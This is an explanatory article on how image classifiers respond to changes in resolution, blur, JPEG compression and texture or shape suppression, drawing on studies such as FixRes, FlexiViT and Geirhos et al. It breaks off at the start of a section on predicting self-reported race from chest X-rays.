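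The obvious correction is to enlarge the test picture by a factor of 1/0.8 = 1.25, from 224 pixels to 280. Touvron and colleagues enlarged the central crop along with the picture, because a 224-pixel crop from a larger picture would cut off more of the subject. Their ResNet-50, trained at 224 pixels, scored 77.0% at a test size of 224, 78.0% at 256, 78.4% at 288, 78.3% at 320 and 76.6% at 448. The best of these sizes, 288, is close to the calculated 280. At 288 pixels, the dog in the example would be 132 pixels wide.

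But larger test pictures also contain more detail, which could explain the gain just as well. Touvron and colleagues have a control that helps here. They trained new networks with random crops of a fixed size, which don't magnify objects in the same way. A network trained like this at 224 pixels scored 74.6% at 224, 75.2% at 256 and 71.7% at 384. The gain from larger test pictures fell from 1.4 points to 0.6, so most of it does seem to come from the magnifying crops. The rest may come from the extra detail. (Abandoning the magnifying crops is not a good solution, since the network without them was 2.4 points worse at 224 pixels.)

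### The final pooling layer

Changing the picture size also changes the size of the feature grid near the end of the network. A ResNet-50 turns a 224-pixel picture into a 7 × 7 grid of positions, with 2,048 features at each. An average pooling layer then averages each feature over the grid, and the final classifier uses the resulting 2,048 numbers. The network can therefore accept pictures of different sizes. A 64-pixel picture gives a 2 × 2 grid and a 448-pixel picture gives a 14 × 14 grid, but both end up as 2,048 averages.

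An average over 4 positions varies more than an average over 49. If a feature responds to only a few places in a picture, a small grid may include none of those places or consist largely of them. Touvron and colleagues measured this on a network trained at 224 pixels. When they reduced the test size from 224 to 64, the share of averages that were exactly zero rose from 0.5% to 29.8%, and the share above 2 rose from 1.2% to 11.9%. At 448 pixels, there were fewer zeros and less spread. In both cases, the final classifier receives numbers outside the range it learned to handle.

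Larger test pictures thus correct the size of objects but disturb these statistics. Touvron and colleagues first tried to fix this with a formula that mapped the new distribution of averages onto the old one. Accuracy did not improve: at 448 pixels it was 76.5% with the formula and 76.6% without. Matching the overall distribution closely is evidently not enough, perhaps because each feature changes differently.

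Fine-tuning, which means training an already trained network a little further, worked better. Touvron and colleagues used the same training pictures at the new test size and adjusted only the final classifier and the batch normalisation layer before the pooling. Batch normalisation standardises the mean and spread of each feature. The table, from the NeurIPS conference version of their paper, gives the percentage of ImageNet test pictures that a ResNet-50 classified correctly before and after fine-tuning.

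| Test size | Trained at 64 | Trained at 128 | Trained at 224 | Trained at 384 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 64 | 63.2 / 63.5 | 48.3 / 53.7 | 29.4 / 41.7 | 12.6 / 27.5 |
| 128 | 68.2 / 71.3 | 73.3 / 73.4 | 65.4 / 67.7 | 48.0 / 55.7 |
| 224 | 55.3 / 66.9 | 75.7 / 77.1 | 77.0 / 77.1 | 70.5 / 71.9 |
| 288 | 42.4 / 62.4 | 73.8 / 76.6 | 78.4 / 78.6 | 75.2 / 75.7 |
| 384 | 23.8 / 55.0 | 69.6 / 74.8 | 77.7 / 79.0 | 78.2 / 78.2 |
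| 448 | 13.0 / 49.7 | 65.8 / 73.0 | 76.6 / 78.4 | 78.8 / 78.8 |

A network trained at 128 pixels and tested at 224 reached 77.1% accuracy after fine-tuning, slightly better than a network trained and tested at 224 in the ordinary way. It also took less time to train. For the network trained at 224, fine-tuning moved the best test size from 288 to 384 pixels and raised the best accuracy from 78.4% to 79.0%.

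The paper also reports 79.8% for a ResNet-50 trained at 224 pixels, but this network was also trained with CutMix, which pastes part of one training picture into another. The main results give its test size as 320 pixels, while an appendix gives 384. CutMix alone, with testing at 224 pixels, gives 78.4%.

The same 2019 paper also set a record accuracy of 86.4% using a single view of each picture. The network was much larger and had learned from 940 million pictures at 224 pixels before being fine-tuned and tested at 320. In a follow-up note, *Fixing the train-test resolution discrepancy: FixEfficientNet*, Touvron, Vedaldi and colleagues (2020) applied the method to EfficientNet, a family of convolutional networks, and raised the record to 88.5%.

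The smaller networks improved most. B0, the smallest EfficientNet, improved from 78.8% to 80.2% when the test size rose from 224 to 320. L2, the largest, improved only from 88.4% to 88.5%, no more than the difference between two runs of the same training. Its creators had trained it at 475 pixels and tested it at 800, so they were already using the effect. On ImageNet-V2, a newly collected test set, the correction lowered the accuracy of B8, another large version, from 76.1% to 75.9%.

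### Which resolution test measures what

A simple resolution test can exaggerate how much a network depends on fine detail, as the column for 224 pixels shows. This network's accuracy falls from 77.0% to 29.4% on 64-pixel pictures, but a network trained at 64 pixels gets 63.2% on the same pictures. Missing information can therefore account for at most 14 of the 48 lost points. The other 34 or so reflect the first network's lack of training on small objects and small grids, and adjusting its last layers alone recovers 12 of them.

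An experimenter can vary size and detail separately by choosing what to feed the network.

| Input | Object size in pixels | Fine detail |
|---|---|---|
| The shrunken picture | smaller | less |
| The shrunken picture, enlarged back | unchanged | less |
| The usual picture, enlarged | larger | unchanged |
| A larger picture made from the original file | larger | more, if the file contains it |

Feeding the shrunken picture directly to an existing model shows how well it handles small inputs, but it is a poor test of reliance on fine detail. Shrinking the picture and enlarging it back is a better control, because the objects keep their size and the final grid keeps its dimensions. A fall in accuracy is still ambiguous, because it could come from the unusual smoothness of the enlarged pictures rather than the loss of detail. Many ImageNet networks were trained on some smooth pictures, because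 the smallest training crops often need enlarging. In the dog example, the smallest crop is 141 pixels across and is enlarged 1.6 times, whereas a picture shrunk to 64 pixels must be enlarged 3.5 times.

The results in the previous section suggest that enlarging shrunken pictures before testing makes a large difference to accuracy. CLIP's ResNet-50 kept 70% of its accuracy when Pathak and colleagues shrank pictures to 64 pixels and enlarged them again. The ResNet-50 of Touvron and colleagues kept 38% when it received 64-pixel pictures directly. The comparison is rough because the two models were trained differently and tested on different sets.

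Random crops cause a less obvious problem in retraining tests. A network trained "at 128 pixels" may have seen much finer detail than a 128-pixel version of the whole picture contains. Shrinking a whole 500-pixel picture to 128 pixels removes patterns that repeat more often than about every 8 original pixels. But a 141-pixel crop of the same picture keeps nearly all its detail when resized to 128, so the network can learn fine texture from crops even though its input size never changes. To remove the detail properly, the experimenter has to shrink the whole picture before cropping, as Chrabaszcz and colleagues did.

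Accuracy depends even on the exact number of pixels. When Touvron and colleagues raised the test size one pixel at a time, accuracy rose and fell irregularly. It dropped where the final grid gained a row and column, which happens every 32 pixels, and the drop just after 256 was large. They used only multiples of 32 in their main experiments. A resolution test that compares 256 with 257 pixels would partly measure the effect of the extra row and column.

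### Vision transformers at new sizes

A vision transformer divides a picture into a grid of patches, usually of 16 × 16 pixels, and turns each patch into a vector. A 224-pixel picture gives 14 × 14 = 196 patches. The rest of the model doesn't use the order of the patches, so the model adds a position embedding to each vector, which is a learned vector that depends on where the patch was. A 448-pixel picture has 784 patches, but the model has learned only 196 position embeddings. The usual solution is to enlarge the 14 × 14 grid of embeddings to 28 × 28 by interpolation, as if it were a small picture. Some newer models use rotary embeddings, which encode positions as rotation angles.

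Bruce (2026), in *Spread Too Thin*, tested 11 public vision transformers on ImageNet with up to 16 times as many patches as in training. To separate size from detail, as the table above suggests, he made the larger pictures in two ways. He either enlarged the picture the model would normally receive, which adds no detail, or prepared a larger one from the original file. The next table shows the results for a small model, DeiT-S, and a large one, AugReg ViT-L, both trained at 224 pixels.

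| Test size | DeiT-S, enlarged | DeiT-S, from original | ViT-L, enlarged | ViT-L, from original |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 224 | 79.9% | 79.9% | 85.8% | 85.8% |
| 320 | 78.7% | 79.6% | 85.1% | 86.0% |
| 448 | 72.4% | 75.8% | 82.9% | 84.5% |
| 640 | 55.9% | 64.0% | 78.8% | 80.7% |
| 896 | 31.3% | 41.2% | 72.0% | 74.6% |

The discrepancy that Touvron and colleagues found persists in a weak form. At 320 pixels, with images prepared from the originals, 7 of the 11 models did better than at their training size, but the gains were small. The larger model in the table gained 0.2 points, compared with 1.4 for the ResNet-50 at 288. Beyond that size, transformers lose more accuracy. Doubling the test size to 448 lowered the ResNet-50's accuracy by only 0.4 points, but lowered DeiT-S's by 4.1 and ViT-L's by 1.3.

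At 320 pixels, all six models with a class token and ordinary position embeddings lost between 0.7 and 1.4 points on enlarged pictures. This complicates the explanation by object size, because enlarging pictures should help if the objects in them are too small, even without new detail. Any gain at 320 pixels came with the extra detail. Object size may still matter, since 320 pixels is above the calculated 280 and interpolated position embeddings could also lower accuracy. But the evidence that larger objects help is much weaker for transformers than for convolutional networks.

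The enlarged pictures also give a stark warning about fixed-model tests. DeiT-S went from 79.9% to 31.3% on pictures that had lost essentially no information. (The files also limit how much detail larger test pictures can add. Only 4,257 of the 50,000 ImageNet test pictures have enough pixels for full detail at 448, and 448 of them at 896.)

Part of the problem lies in attention, the operation transformers use to combine information from different patches. For each patch, attention computes a weighted average over all patches, with weights that add up to one. A patch with score s gets a weight of eˢ divided by the sum of these exponentials over all patches. Suppose one important patch has half the weight and 196 equally unimportant patches share the other half. With 16 times as many unimportant patches and the same scores, the important patch gets only 6% of the weight.

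Bruce counteracts this by multiplying every score by ln N / ln M, where N is the number of vectors the model attends to in the test and M is the number in training. With 16 times as many patches, the factor is about 1.52, which brings the important patch back to about half. This raised DeiT-S from 31.3% to 53.2% on the enlarged pictures without any training. The improvement was typically much smaller, with the 11 models recovering a median of 23% of their lost accuracy. One model became slightly worse, and none regained its accuracy at the training size. The rotary models also lost accuracy and benefited from the scaling, so interpolating position embeddings cannot be the whole cause.

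The content of the patches probably accounts for much of the rest. After a fourfold enlargement, a 16-pixel patch covers only 4 × 4 pixels of the picture at its usual size, so most patches are nearly uniform. When Bruce repeated each patch 16 times inside the model without changing its content, the seven public models he tried lost 0.8 to 6.1 points, compared with 19 to 48 for real enlargement.

### Models trained for several sizes

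Beyer, Izmailov and colleagues (2022), in *FlexiViT*, enlarged the patches together with the picture, which keeps their number and content the same. The first layer of a transformer multiplies each pixel in a patch by a learned weight and adds up the results. If both the patch and its grid of weights become twice as wide by ordinary interpolation, the sum has four times as many terms and comes out about four times too large. Beyer and colleagues instead calculated new weights that give the same sum for the enlarged patch as the old weights gave for the original. With B for the matrix that enlarges a patch and w for the old weights, the new weights are

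B(BᵀB)⁻¹w.

A pretrained transformer kept nearly constant accuracy on enlarged pictures when its first layer was adjusted to match the enlargement.

Beyer and colleagues also trained a model, FlexiViT, to accept many patch sizes. They kept pictures at 240 × 240 pixels and chose a patch size between 8 and 48 pixels at random at each training step, resizing the first-layer weights and position embeddings to fit. Ordinary transformers quickly lost accuracy as the patch size moved away from the one used in training, while FlexiViT roughly matched models trained specifically for 16-pixel and 30-pixel patches. After fine-tuning on ImageNet with an 8 × 8 grid of patches, it scored 81.8% on that grid and 85.3% on a 24 × 24 grid.

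This 3.5-point gain came from dividing the same picture into smaller patches. Extra input pixels usually bring extra patches and computation, so a transformer's improvement at higher resolution is not necessarily due to finer detail in the picture. Patch size also affects how much a transformer relies on texture rather than shape. Beyer and colleagues found that FlexiViT's preference for texture over shape at each patch size resembled that of an ordinary transformer trained at that size. Changing the patch size during a test may therefore change the reliance on texture that the test is supposed to measure.

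Other researchers trained models on pictures of several sizes. *ResFormer* (2022) trained on each picture at 128, 160 and 224 pixels, and at all three sizes it outperformed models trained at a single size. *Patch n' Pack* (Dehghani, Mustafa and colleagues, 2023) introduced NaViT, which keeps each picture's proportions and packs patches from several pictures into one sequence, so the pictures can have different sizes. It has separate embeddings for horizontal and vertical position, so its training data need not include every combination of the two. For the same amount of computation, models trained on a range of sizes did at least as well as models trained at one size, even when tested at that size. NaViT's calibration error, the typical gap between its confidence and its actual accuracy, stayed between 0.045 and 0.047 as the number of patches went from 128 to 1,024.

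*DINOv3* (2025) describes a widely used image model from Meta, which learned without labels. Its training ends with a phase on pictures of mixed sizes up to 768 pixels, for which the paper cites FixRes. This phase brought only a small gain on ImageNet but a clearer one for tasks that depend on local features, such as outlining objects. *Do Vision Transformers Need All-to-All Attention?* (2026) gives ImageNet accuracy for DINOv3 and its predecessor DINOv2 at four sizes. (DINOv2 uses 14-pixel patches, so its actual sizes differ by a few pixels.)

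| Model | 256 | 384 | 512 | 768 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2, small | 78.77% | 79.76% | 79.94% | 79.41% |
| DINOv2, base | 82.45% | 83.02% | 83.34% | 82.81% |
| DINOv3, small | 77.31% | 78.43% | 78.81% | 78.55% |
| DINOv3, base | 83.56% | 84.14% | 84.15% | 84.08% |
| DINOv3, large | 86.40% | 86.67% | 86.67% | 86.74% |

Tripling the image size changes the accuracy of the large DINOv3 by only about a third of a point. The small one gains 1.5 points between 256 and 512 pixels, as much as the ResNet-50 gained in 2019, but its accuracy does not collapse at larger sizes. These figures slightly overstate how well the models handle changes in size, because the researchers trained a new final classifier for each size, a remedy similar to FixRes. Training on several sizes also seems to improve the features themselves. In *What DINO saw* (2026), models trained without varied sizes failed to separate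 regions such as an animal's head and body, while models trained with them succeeded across a range of input sizes.

A different form of the rounding problem affects models that answer questions about pictures. Many adapt the number of patches, or of larger tiles, to the picture's dimensions. Hu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Reading Right, Answering Wrong* that these numbers change in whole steps, so a small resize can alter both the pixels and how the model divides them up. They also cite earlier work in which adding a border changed accuracy. Shrinking a picture changes how such a model divides it into patches, unless the picture is enlarged to exactly its old dimensions before the model receives it.

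## Blurred and compressed photographs shown to people and to ImageNet networks

A blur that barely affects people's ability to recognise a photograph can make an ImageNet network mislabel it. Experiments suggest that much of the networks' loss of accuracy under blur comes from too little training on blurred pictures. Networks trained on sharp pictures also seem to favour fine detail, which blur removes, so the earlier explanation that they fail because they rely on such detail is partly right.

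### Early tests with blur and JPEG

Dodge and Karam (2016), in *Understanding How Image Quality Affects Deep Neural Networks*, tested four ImageNet networks, without retraining, on blurred and JPEG-compressed versions of 10,000 test photographs, ten from each class. The Gaussian blur ranged from σ = 1 to σ = 9 pixels, and the JPEG quality from 20 down to 2. All four networks lost a lot of accuracy even at moderate blur. At σ = 2, one of them labelled a Persian cat as a toy poodle. Dodge and Karam suggested that the networks might be relying on specific textures, which blur removes.

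JPEG compression did much less harm. Accuracy did not fall significantly between quality 100 and quality 20, and began to decline only below about 10. The texture explanation does not easily account for this, because JPEG at quality 20 also removes much of the fine detail. At that quality, the formula in the first section gives a step of 248 for the finest pattern in each block, so any coefficient for that pattern below 124 in magnitude becomes zero. Faint texture rarely produces coefficients that large.

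One possible reason for the difference is that JPEG preserves strong edges much better than blur does, and the networks may rely more on sharp edges than on faint texture. Another is that the networks were trained on ImageNet's JPEG files, which are mildly compressed but rarely heavily blurred. A test that doesn't retrain the networks cannot separate these explanations.

### People and networks on the same pictures

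*Generalisation in humans and deep neural networks* (Geirhos, Medina Temme and colleagues, 2018) compared people with three ImageNet networks on twelve kinds of image degradation. Each picture showed an object from one of 16 everyday categories, such as dog, car or chair. People saw it for a fifth of a second, followed by a noise pattern meant to interrupt visual processing, and then had 1.5 seconds to click on a category. To get comparable answers from the networks, the researchers added up the probabilities of all the ImageNet classes within each category, so that more than a hundred breeds counted as "dog".

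In the blur experiment, six people and the three networks classified greyscale pictures blurred by up to σ = 40 pixels. People did clearly better than all three networks, both here and with noise and rotation. People and networks performed similarly when only the colours changed.

People and networks also made different kinds of mistakes. As the pictures got worse, people kept using all 16 categories about equally often, while the networks increasingly favoured a few. Under strong noise, ResNet-152 called almost everything a bottle. It also became more confident as the blur got stronger. If blur had only removed evidence, the network should have become less confident, so this looks more like a network misreading unfamiliar input.

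Saving test images as JPEGs can itself lower accuracy. Geirhos and colleagues at first saved their degraded images in this format. When they repeated the low-contrast test with PNG, a lossless format, both people and networks did better (people by 2.68 percentage points). Lowering the contrast shrinks every JPEG coefficient, so more of them round to zero. They used PNG for the blur experiment.

### Networks trained on the distortion

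Geirhos and colleagues then trained new 50-layer networks from scratch, each on one kind of distortion. Each network beat people by a large margin on the distortion it was trained on. Blurred pictures therefore contain enough information for an ordinary network to outperform people who see them briefly, so lost information cannot fully explain why networks trained on sharp pictures do so much worse on them.

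Dodge and Karam had reached a different result in *A Study and Comparison of Human and Deep Learning Recognition Performance* (2017). Training on distorted pictures improved the networks in both studies, but in Dodge and Karam's study people still did better on blurred and noisy pictures. Dodge and Karam fine-tuned existing networks instead of training new ones, and their participants could click on a class to see example pictures of it. Whether people or networks do better may depend on choices like these.

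The specialists gained little on distortions they had not been trained on. Some did slightly better than an ordinary network and others did worse. The most striking case involved two kinds of noise that look much alike to people: uniform noise, which shifts every pixel by a random amount, and salt-and-pepper noise, which turns random pixels black or white. A network trained on either kind scored close to chance on the other. Networks trained on eight other distortions still scored only 11% to 14% on the kind of noise left out of their training, where guessing gives about 6% and a specialist trained on that noise scored above 70%. The noisy pictures therefore still contained much more evidence than the low scores suggested.

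In *On the Performance of Convolutional Neural Networks under High and Low Frequency*, Yedla and Dubey (2020) measured the effect of blur on two sets of small photographs, CIFAR-10 (ten classes) and TinyImageNet (200 classes). They first tested networks trained on the original pictures, then trained again with one filtered copy of each picture added. The copies were either blurred or high-pass filtered, which leaves mainly edges. The table shows the accuracy before and after, with the widest filters they used.

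| Dataset | Test pictures | Trained on originals | Filtered copies added |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | original | 94.95% | 93.94% |
| CIFAR-10 | blurred, σ = 1.5 | 16.14% | 82.91% |
| CIFAR-10 | high-pass, σ = 1 | 14.04% | 84.87% |
| TinyImageNet | original | 71.41% | 70.00% |
| TinyImageNet | blurred, σ = 1.5 | 25.51% | 49.71% |
| TinyImageNet | high-pass, σ = 1 | 1.42% | 23.73% |

A blur of σ = 1.5 is severe on a CIFAR-10 picture, which is 32 pixels wide. It lowered the first network's accuracy by 79 points, and training on blurred pictures recovered 67 of them, so missing detail accounts for at most about 12. On TinyImageNet, a gap of nearly 22 points remained after training. Blur may have removed more of the information needed to separate 200 classes, or the network may have learned to use less of the information that remained, because its training was shorter and left the first layers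 unchanged.

The same network got about 83% of blurred CIFAR-10 pictures right and about 85% of pictures reduced mainly to edges by high-pass filtering. Either coarse or fine content is enough for most of these pictures, so these results do not show which one the original network used.

Yoshihara, Fukiage and Nishida (2023), in *Does training with blurred images bring convolutional neural networks closer to humans*, trained one version of AlexNet only on pictures blurred with σ = 4. It did well only on pictures with about that much blur and lost accuracy on sharp ones, even though a sharp picture contains all the coarse content of its blurred version plus finer detail. This is perhaps the clearest evidence that unfamiliarity alone can lower accuracy.

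### What training on blur changes

Yoshihara and colleagues trained a network on an equal mixture of sharp and blurred pictures. It tolerated blur about as well as people did over a wide range of blur strengths. Another network started with blurred pictures that gradually became sharper, roughly as a baby's eyesight develops, and spent the last third of its training on sharp pictures only. It ended up little better with blur than a network that had never seen blurred pictures.

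Jang and Tong (2024), in *Improved modeling of human vision by incorporating robustness to blur*, describe the same kind of forgetting in their earlier work, where networks trained first on blurred objects could recognise them initially but quickly lost the ability as they learned to use fine detail in clearer pictures. This is good evidence for the part of the simple explanation that still holds, which is that ordinary training leads a network to rely more on fine detail when it is available.

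In the 2024 study, Jang and Tong trained eight convolutional architectures in three ways. The standard versions were trained only on sharp pictures. For the weak-blur versions, about 69% of the pictures were sharp and most of the rest had a blur of σ = 1, to imitate how often things are out of focus in everyday vision. The strong-blur versions used σ = 0 (sharp), 1, 2, 4 and 8 equally often.

The researchers then showed the networks striped patterns and recorded which spacing made each internal unit respond most. Units responded most to the finest stripes in the standard networks, to the coarsest in the strong-blur networks, and to intermediate stripes in the weak-blur networks. The pattern a unit responds to most does not necessarily determine the label, but these responses are more direct evidence of a bias towards fine detail than a drop in accuracy under blur.

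Jang and Tong also used the standard test of shape against texture, which Geirhos and other colleagues introduced in 2019. Each picture combines the outline of one object with the surface of another, such as a bottle covered in the texture of clocks. The network's answer shows whether it relied on shape ("bottle") or texture ("clock"). Standard networks mostly relied on texture. The strong-blur networks chose shape more than 60% of the time, but still less often than people did.

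The shift was small with weak blur, and Yoshihara and colleagues also found only a slight shift in their mixed network. The amount of blur probably explains much of the difference, though they also used a smaller training set and mainly one architecture. In a harder test, they covered alternate squares of each picture in grey. People cope fairly well with this, apparently by using the overall arrangement of what remains. Training on blur did not help the network do the same, so a network can learn to tolerate blur without learning to use global shape as people do.

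Training on blur did help with many other distortions. ImageNet-C is a benchmark that applies 19 kinds of degradation to ImageNet's test pictures, and Jang and Tong found a significant improvement on 14 of them, including several kinds of pixel noise, JPEG compression and pixelation. Strong blur training did not help with lower contrast or with simulated fog, frost and snow. Five of the 19 are forms of blur, including the Gaussian blur used in training, so 14 somewhat overstates how far the benefit extends to other distortions.

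Jang and Tong point out that their result contradicts the claim that training on one distortion does not carry over to others. The gain on noise does seem to be a counterexample. A plausible reason is that averaging over a Gaussian with σ = 2 reduces independent pixel noise to about 14% of its strength, so a network that responds to coarse patterns gets some protection from noise without training on it. A network trained on salt-and-pepper noise need not learn to average in this way. It could instead learn to ignore pure black and white pixels, which would not help with uniform noise.

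### Accuracy lost to JPEG and regained

Ehrlich, Davis and colleagues (2020), in *Analyzing and Mitigating JPEG Compression Defects in Deep Learning*, tested a wider range of models, including nine ImageNet classifiers and models that locate or outline objects, at JPEG qualities from 90 down to 10. Accuracy fell steeply under heavy to moderate compression, and the losses were generally larger on more complex tasks. Dodge and Karam had reported better results for four older classifiers, which lost little accuracy down to a quality of about 10.

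Ehrlich and colleagues tried three remedies. The first was to fine-tune the model on pictures compressed at random quality levels, which generally worked best for classifiers but reduced accuracy somewhat on uncompressed pictures. The second was to repair the JPEG damage with a separate network before giving each picture to the original model, which also helped greatly.

The third remedy was to train the repair network to bring the classifier's raw scores for each compressed and repaired training picture closer to its scores for the original. This needs no labels and leaves the classifier unchanged. It worked nearly as well as fine-tuning overall and better on some tasks. The classifiers MobileNetV2 and EfficientNet also gained more from it than from fine-tuning.

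Repairing compressed pictures before classifying them is a useful check on a fixed-model test because it makes the pictures more familiar to the model without changing the model. A repair network has only the compressed picture and what it has learned about photographs in general, so if accuracy recovers, the compressed picture probably still held much of the evidence in a form the classifier could not use. A repair network trained on a classifier's scores might instead learn changes that help only that classifier, but Ehrlich and colleagues found that a repair network trained with one classifier also helped others.

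Repairing a degraded image does not always help a classifier, as Pathak and colleagues found when they tested super-resolution programs. The restored detail helps only if it resembles the detail in the classifier's training images.

### Normalised accuracy

A network that was more accurate to begin with will often be more accurate on filtered pictures too, even if the filter harms it more. Kumar, Houlsby and colleagues (2022), in *Do better ImageNet classifiers assess perceptual similarity better?*, therefore use normalised accuracy, which is the accuracy on filtered pictures divided by the accuracy on clean ones. (Pathak and colleagues measured the same share for shrunken pictures.)

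A network that scores 60% on clean pictures and 45% on filtered ones has a normalised accuracy of 0.75. A weaker network that scores 30% and 24% has a normalised accuracy of 0.80, because it lost a smaller share of its clean accuracy.

Kumar and colleagues plot this value against the width r of a square low-pass filter, on pictures 64 pixels wide. At r = 64 the filter keeps everything, so the curve ends at 1. Along the horizontal and vertical directions, r = 40 keeps waves of up to 20 cycles per picture, with periods of 3.2 pixels or more. At r = 50 the limit is 25 cycles, or a period of about 2.6 pixels. If the curve rises steeply between these two widths, the network benefits a lot from very fine detail, with periods between 2.6 and 3.2 pixels. If the curve is nearly flat there, the network does not need that detail.

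The curve for ResNet-6, a network with only six layers, rises more steeply in this range than the curve for ResNet-200. By this measure, the smaller network depends more on the finest detail, although it is much less accurate overall.

Kumar and colleagues investigated why accurate networks often measure visual similarity poorly. They used a dataset in which people saw a small image patch and two distorted versions of it, then chose the version closer to the original. A network's perceptual score measures how well the distances between its internal features agree with those choices. ResNet-6 scored 69.1 and ResNet-200 scored 67.6. An untrained network scores 64.3, and the highest possible score is 73.9 because people disagree with one another.

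Kumar and colleagues conclude that models with low perceptual scores are not necessarily more reliant on high frequencies, contrary to one hypothesis. Their curves show that ResNet-6 and a ResNet-200 whose training was stopped early both depended more on fine detail than the fully trained ResNet-200, and both had better perceptual scores.

Longer training made ResNet-200 less dependent on the finest detail. This does not contradict the forgetting described above, because the two results concern different frequencies. The strongest blur in the gradual training of Yoshihara and colleagues halves the amplitude of waves at about 10 cycles per picture, while the relevant part of Kumar's curves lies between 20 and 25. The curves also come from testing a fixed model, so a flat curve does not show that a network ignores fine detail when it is present.

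### Suppressing texture, shape and colour separately

The claim that convolutional networks rely more on texture than shape is based in large part on pictures that combine the shape of one class with the texture of another. Burgert and colleagues give several reasons to doubt this evidence. The added texture also carries colours and pieces of outline. It covers the background as well as the object, so the picture contains more evidence for the texture's class than for the shape's. The people in the original experiment answered by clicking on silhouettes, which may have biased them towards shape. And a network could classify by texture when the two conflict, yet still classify ordinary photographs well without it.

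They instead suppress one kind of information at a time, using two operations for each kind, and measure how much accuracy remains.

| Suppressed | Main operation | Alternative |
|---|---|---|
| Shape | cut the picture into squares and shuffle them | rotate each square in place |
| Texture | bilateral filter | Gaussian blur |
| Colour | convert to greyscale | shuffle the colour channels |

Blur is the secondary operation because it preserves brightness gradients less well than the other filter. But both filters score about 0.74 on the other measure of preserved shape, which compares edge maps, and blur removes more texture, so making it the main operation would also have been defensible.

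Twenty people and a range of networks classified 800 photographs from 16 categories. The table shows accuracy on the altered photographs as a share of accuracy on the originals, for people and six of the networks. ViT is an ordinary vision transformer, and the last row is for a vision transformer trained with CLIP.

| | Shuffled, 3 × 3 | Shuffled, 6 × 6 | Bilateral filter | Greyscale |
|---|---|---|---|---|
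| People | 96.5% | 76.3% | 97.9% | 99.9% |
| ResNet-50, standard training | 83.2% | 27.6% | 79.5% | 92.4% |
| ResNet-50, modern training | 94.3% | 61.8% | 86.7% | 94.8% |
| EfficientNet | 87.0% | 24.0% | 89.2% | 98.7% |
| MobileNetV3 | 79.5% | 21.7% | 76.1% | 85.9% |
| ViT | 93.0% | 63.6% | 92.1% | 97.7% |
| CLIP | 95.9% | 75.8% | 94.9% | 98.4% |

A 3 × 3 shuffle breaks up the overall outline but leaves large parts of the object intact, and the standard ResNet-50 lost about as much from it as from smoothing the texture. The 6 × 6 shuffle also breaks up the parts, and did far more damage. Burgert and colleagues therefore say that such networks depend on local shape. CLIP came closest to people, and the researchers attribute this to learning from captions. But CLIP had also learned from 400 million pictures, hundreds of times as many as ImageNet contains, so the captions may not be the whole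 reason.

The photographs were unusually easy for a network because the researchers mostly chose ones that a ResNet-50 had classified with the greatest confidence. In a separate analysis of all 1,000 ImageNet classes, accuracy fell to an average of 62% of its original level after bilateral filtering and 24% after the 6 × 6 shuffle. Texture therefore matters more than the 80% figure for the easy photographs suggests. Shuffling still reduced accuracy more than smoothing did in 88% of the classes. Zebra, corn, spider's web and stone wall were among the classes that withstood shuffling unusually well, as they have a repeating pattern that survives in every piece.

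Burgert and colleagues measured how much of the damage comes from the false edges between the squares by drawing the edges from a shuffled picture onto the original, leaving everything else in place. With an 8 × 8 grid, the standard ResNet-50 kept 54% of its accuracy with the lines alone and 7% after shuffling, so the lines caused about half as much loss as shuffling did. The lines also interrupt real outlines a little, so not all of that loss is due to unfamiliar edges. ConvNeXtV2, a more recent convolutional network, kept 91% with the lines and 35% after shuffling, which is stronger evidence that the arrangement of the squares matters.

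A harder problem is that shape suppression and texture suppression can't be measured in a common unit. By the researchers' measures, the bilateral filter left about 52% of the texture, while the 6 × 6 shuffle left about 18% of the shape. A stronger filter would have reduced the networks' accuracy further. The results show convincingly that most of these networks still do well on easy photographs after much of the texture is removed, which counts against a built-in dependence on texture. The ranking of shape above texture is less certain, because it depends on how strongly the experimenters suppressed each one.

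### Everyday, medical and satellite pictures

Burgert and colleagues then trained the same architecture, ResNet-50, on five datasets from each of three fields. The datasets have different numbers of classes, so the researchers corrected the share of accuracy kept for guessing:

(accuracy on altered pictures − chance) / (accuracy on originals − chance).

A two-class classifier that falls from 90% to 50% therefore scores 0 instead of 0.56.

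On everyday photographs, including flowers, pets and the ImageNet classes, shuffling did the most damage, while smoothing and greyscale did little. On medical pictures, removing colour generally did the most harm, except on a set of chest X-rays, which were already grey. Smoothing did moderate harm on tissue slides and blood cells but little on photographs of the retina or skin. Satellite and aerial pictures were the most sensitive to smoothing, and removing their colour also did noticeable harm. The researchers found much the same pattern when they smoothed with Gaussian blur instead of the bilateral filter.

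For satellite pictures, "texture" is a slightly misleading name for what the filter removes. A residential area seen from above is a pattern of small houses, and a filter several pixels wide removes the shape of each house as well as the surface of its roof. The test shows that the network needs detail at that scale, but not whether it treats the houses as objects or as a texture.

Differences in training also explain some of the contrast between fields. In the main comparison, most of the networks for everyday photographs were pretrained on ImageNet, while the medical and satellite networks were trained from scratch. Without pretraining, the networks for everyday photographs became more sensitive to losing texture and colour. Satellite networks that were pretrained on ImageNet lost up to 20% less accuracy when the researchers suppressed texture or colour, and up to 7% more when they suppressed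 shape.

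## Predicting self-reported race from chest X-rays reduced to a few pixels

Neural networks can predict a patient's self-reported race from a chest X-ray with high accuracy, and they still do better than chance when the X-ray is reduced to 4 × 4 pixels. Radiologists know of no reliable visible sign of race in these images. Gichoya, Banerjee and colleagues (2022), in *AI recognition of patient race in medical imaging*, degraded the X-rays in many ways to find out what the networks were responding to, but did not find it. Ma, Quinzan and colleagues (2026), in *AI alignment in medical imaging*, still describe the mechanism as unclear. The 2022 experiments do rule out some explanations, and later work suggests that the way hospitals take X-rays partly explains the predictions.

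Gichoya and colleagues treat race as a social, political and legal category, distinct from genetic ancestry. They used three collections of chest X-rays, each with more than 220,000 images: MIMIC-CXR from a hospital in Boston, CheXpert from Stanford, and a private collection from Emory University in Atlanta. The networks had to distinguish Asian, Black and White patients. An AUC of 0.97 for "Black" means that, 97% of the time, a randomly chosen X-ray of a Black patient gets a higher score for "Black" than a randomly chosen X-ray of an Asian or White patient.

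A ResNet-34, a fairly small convolutional network, scored between 0.97 and 0.99 on new patients from the collection it had trained on, and between 0.91 and 0.98 on the other two collections. Networks that separated Black from White patients scored 0.91 on neck X-rays, 0.87 on hand X-rays and 0.81 on mammograms. Radiologists perform no better than chance at this task, according to the *Summary of the National Cancer Institute 2023 Virtual Workshop*.

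### Body size, disease and bone density

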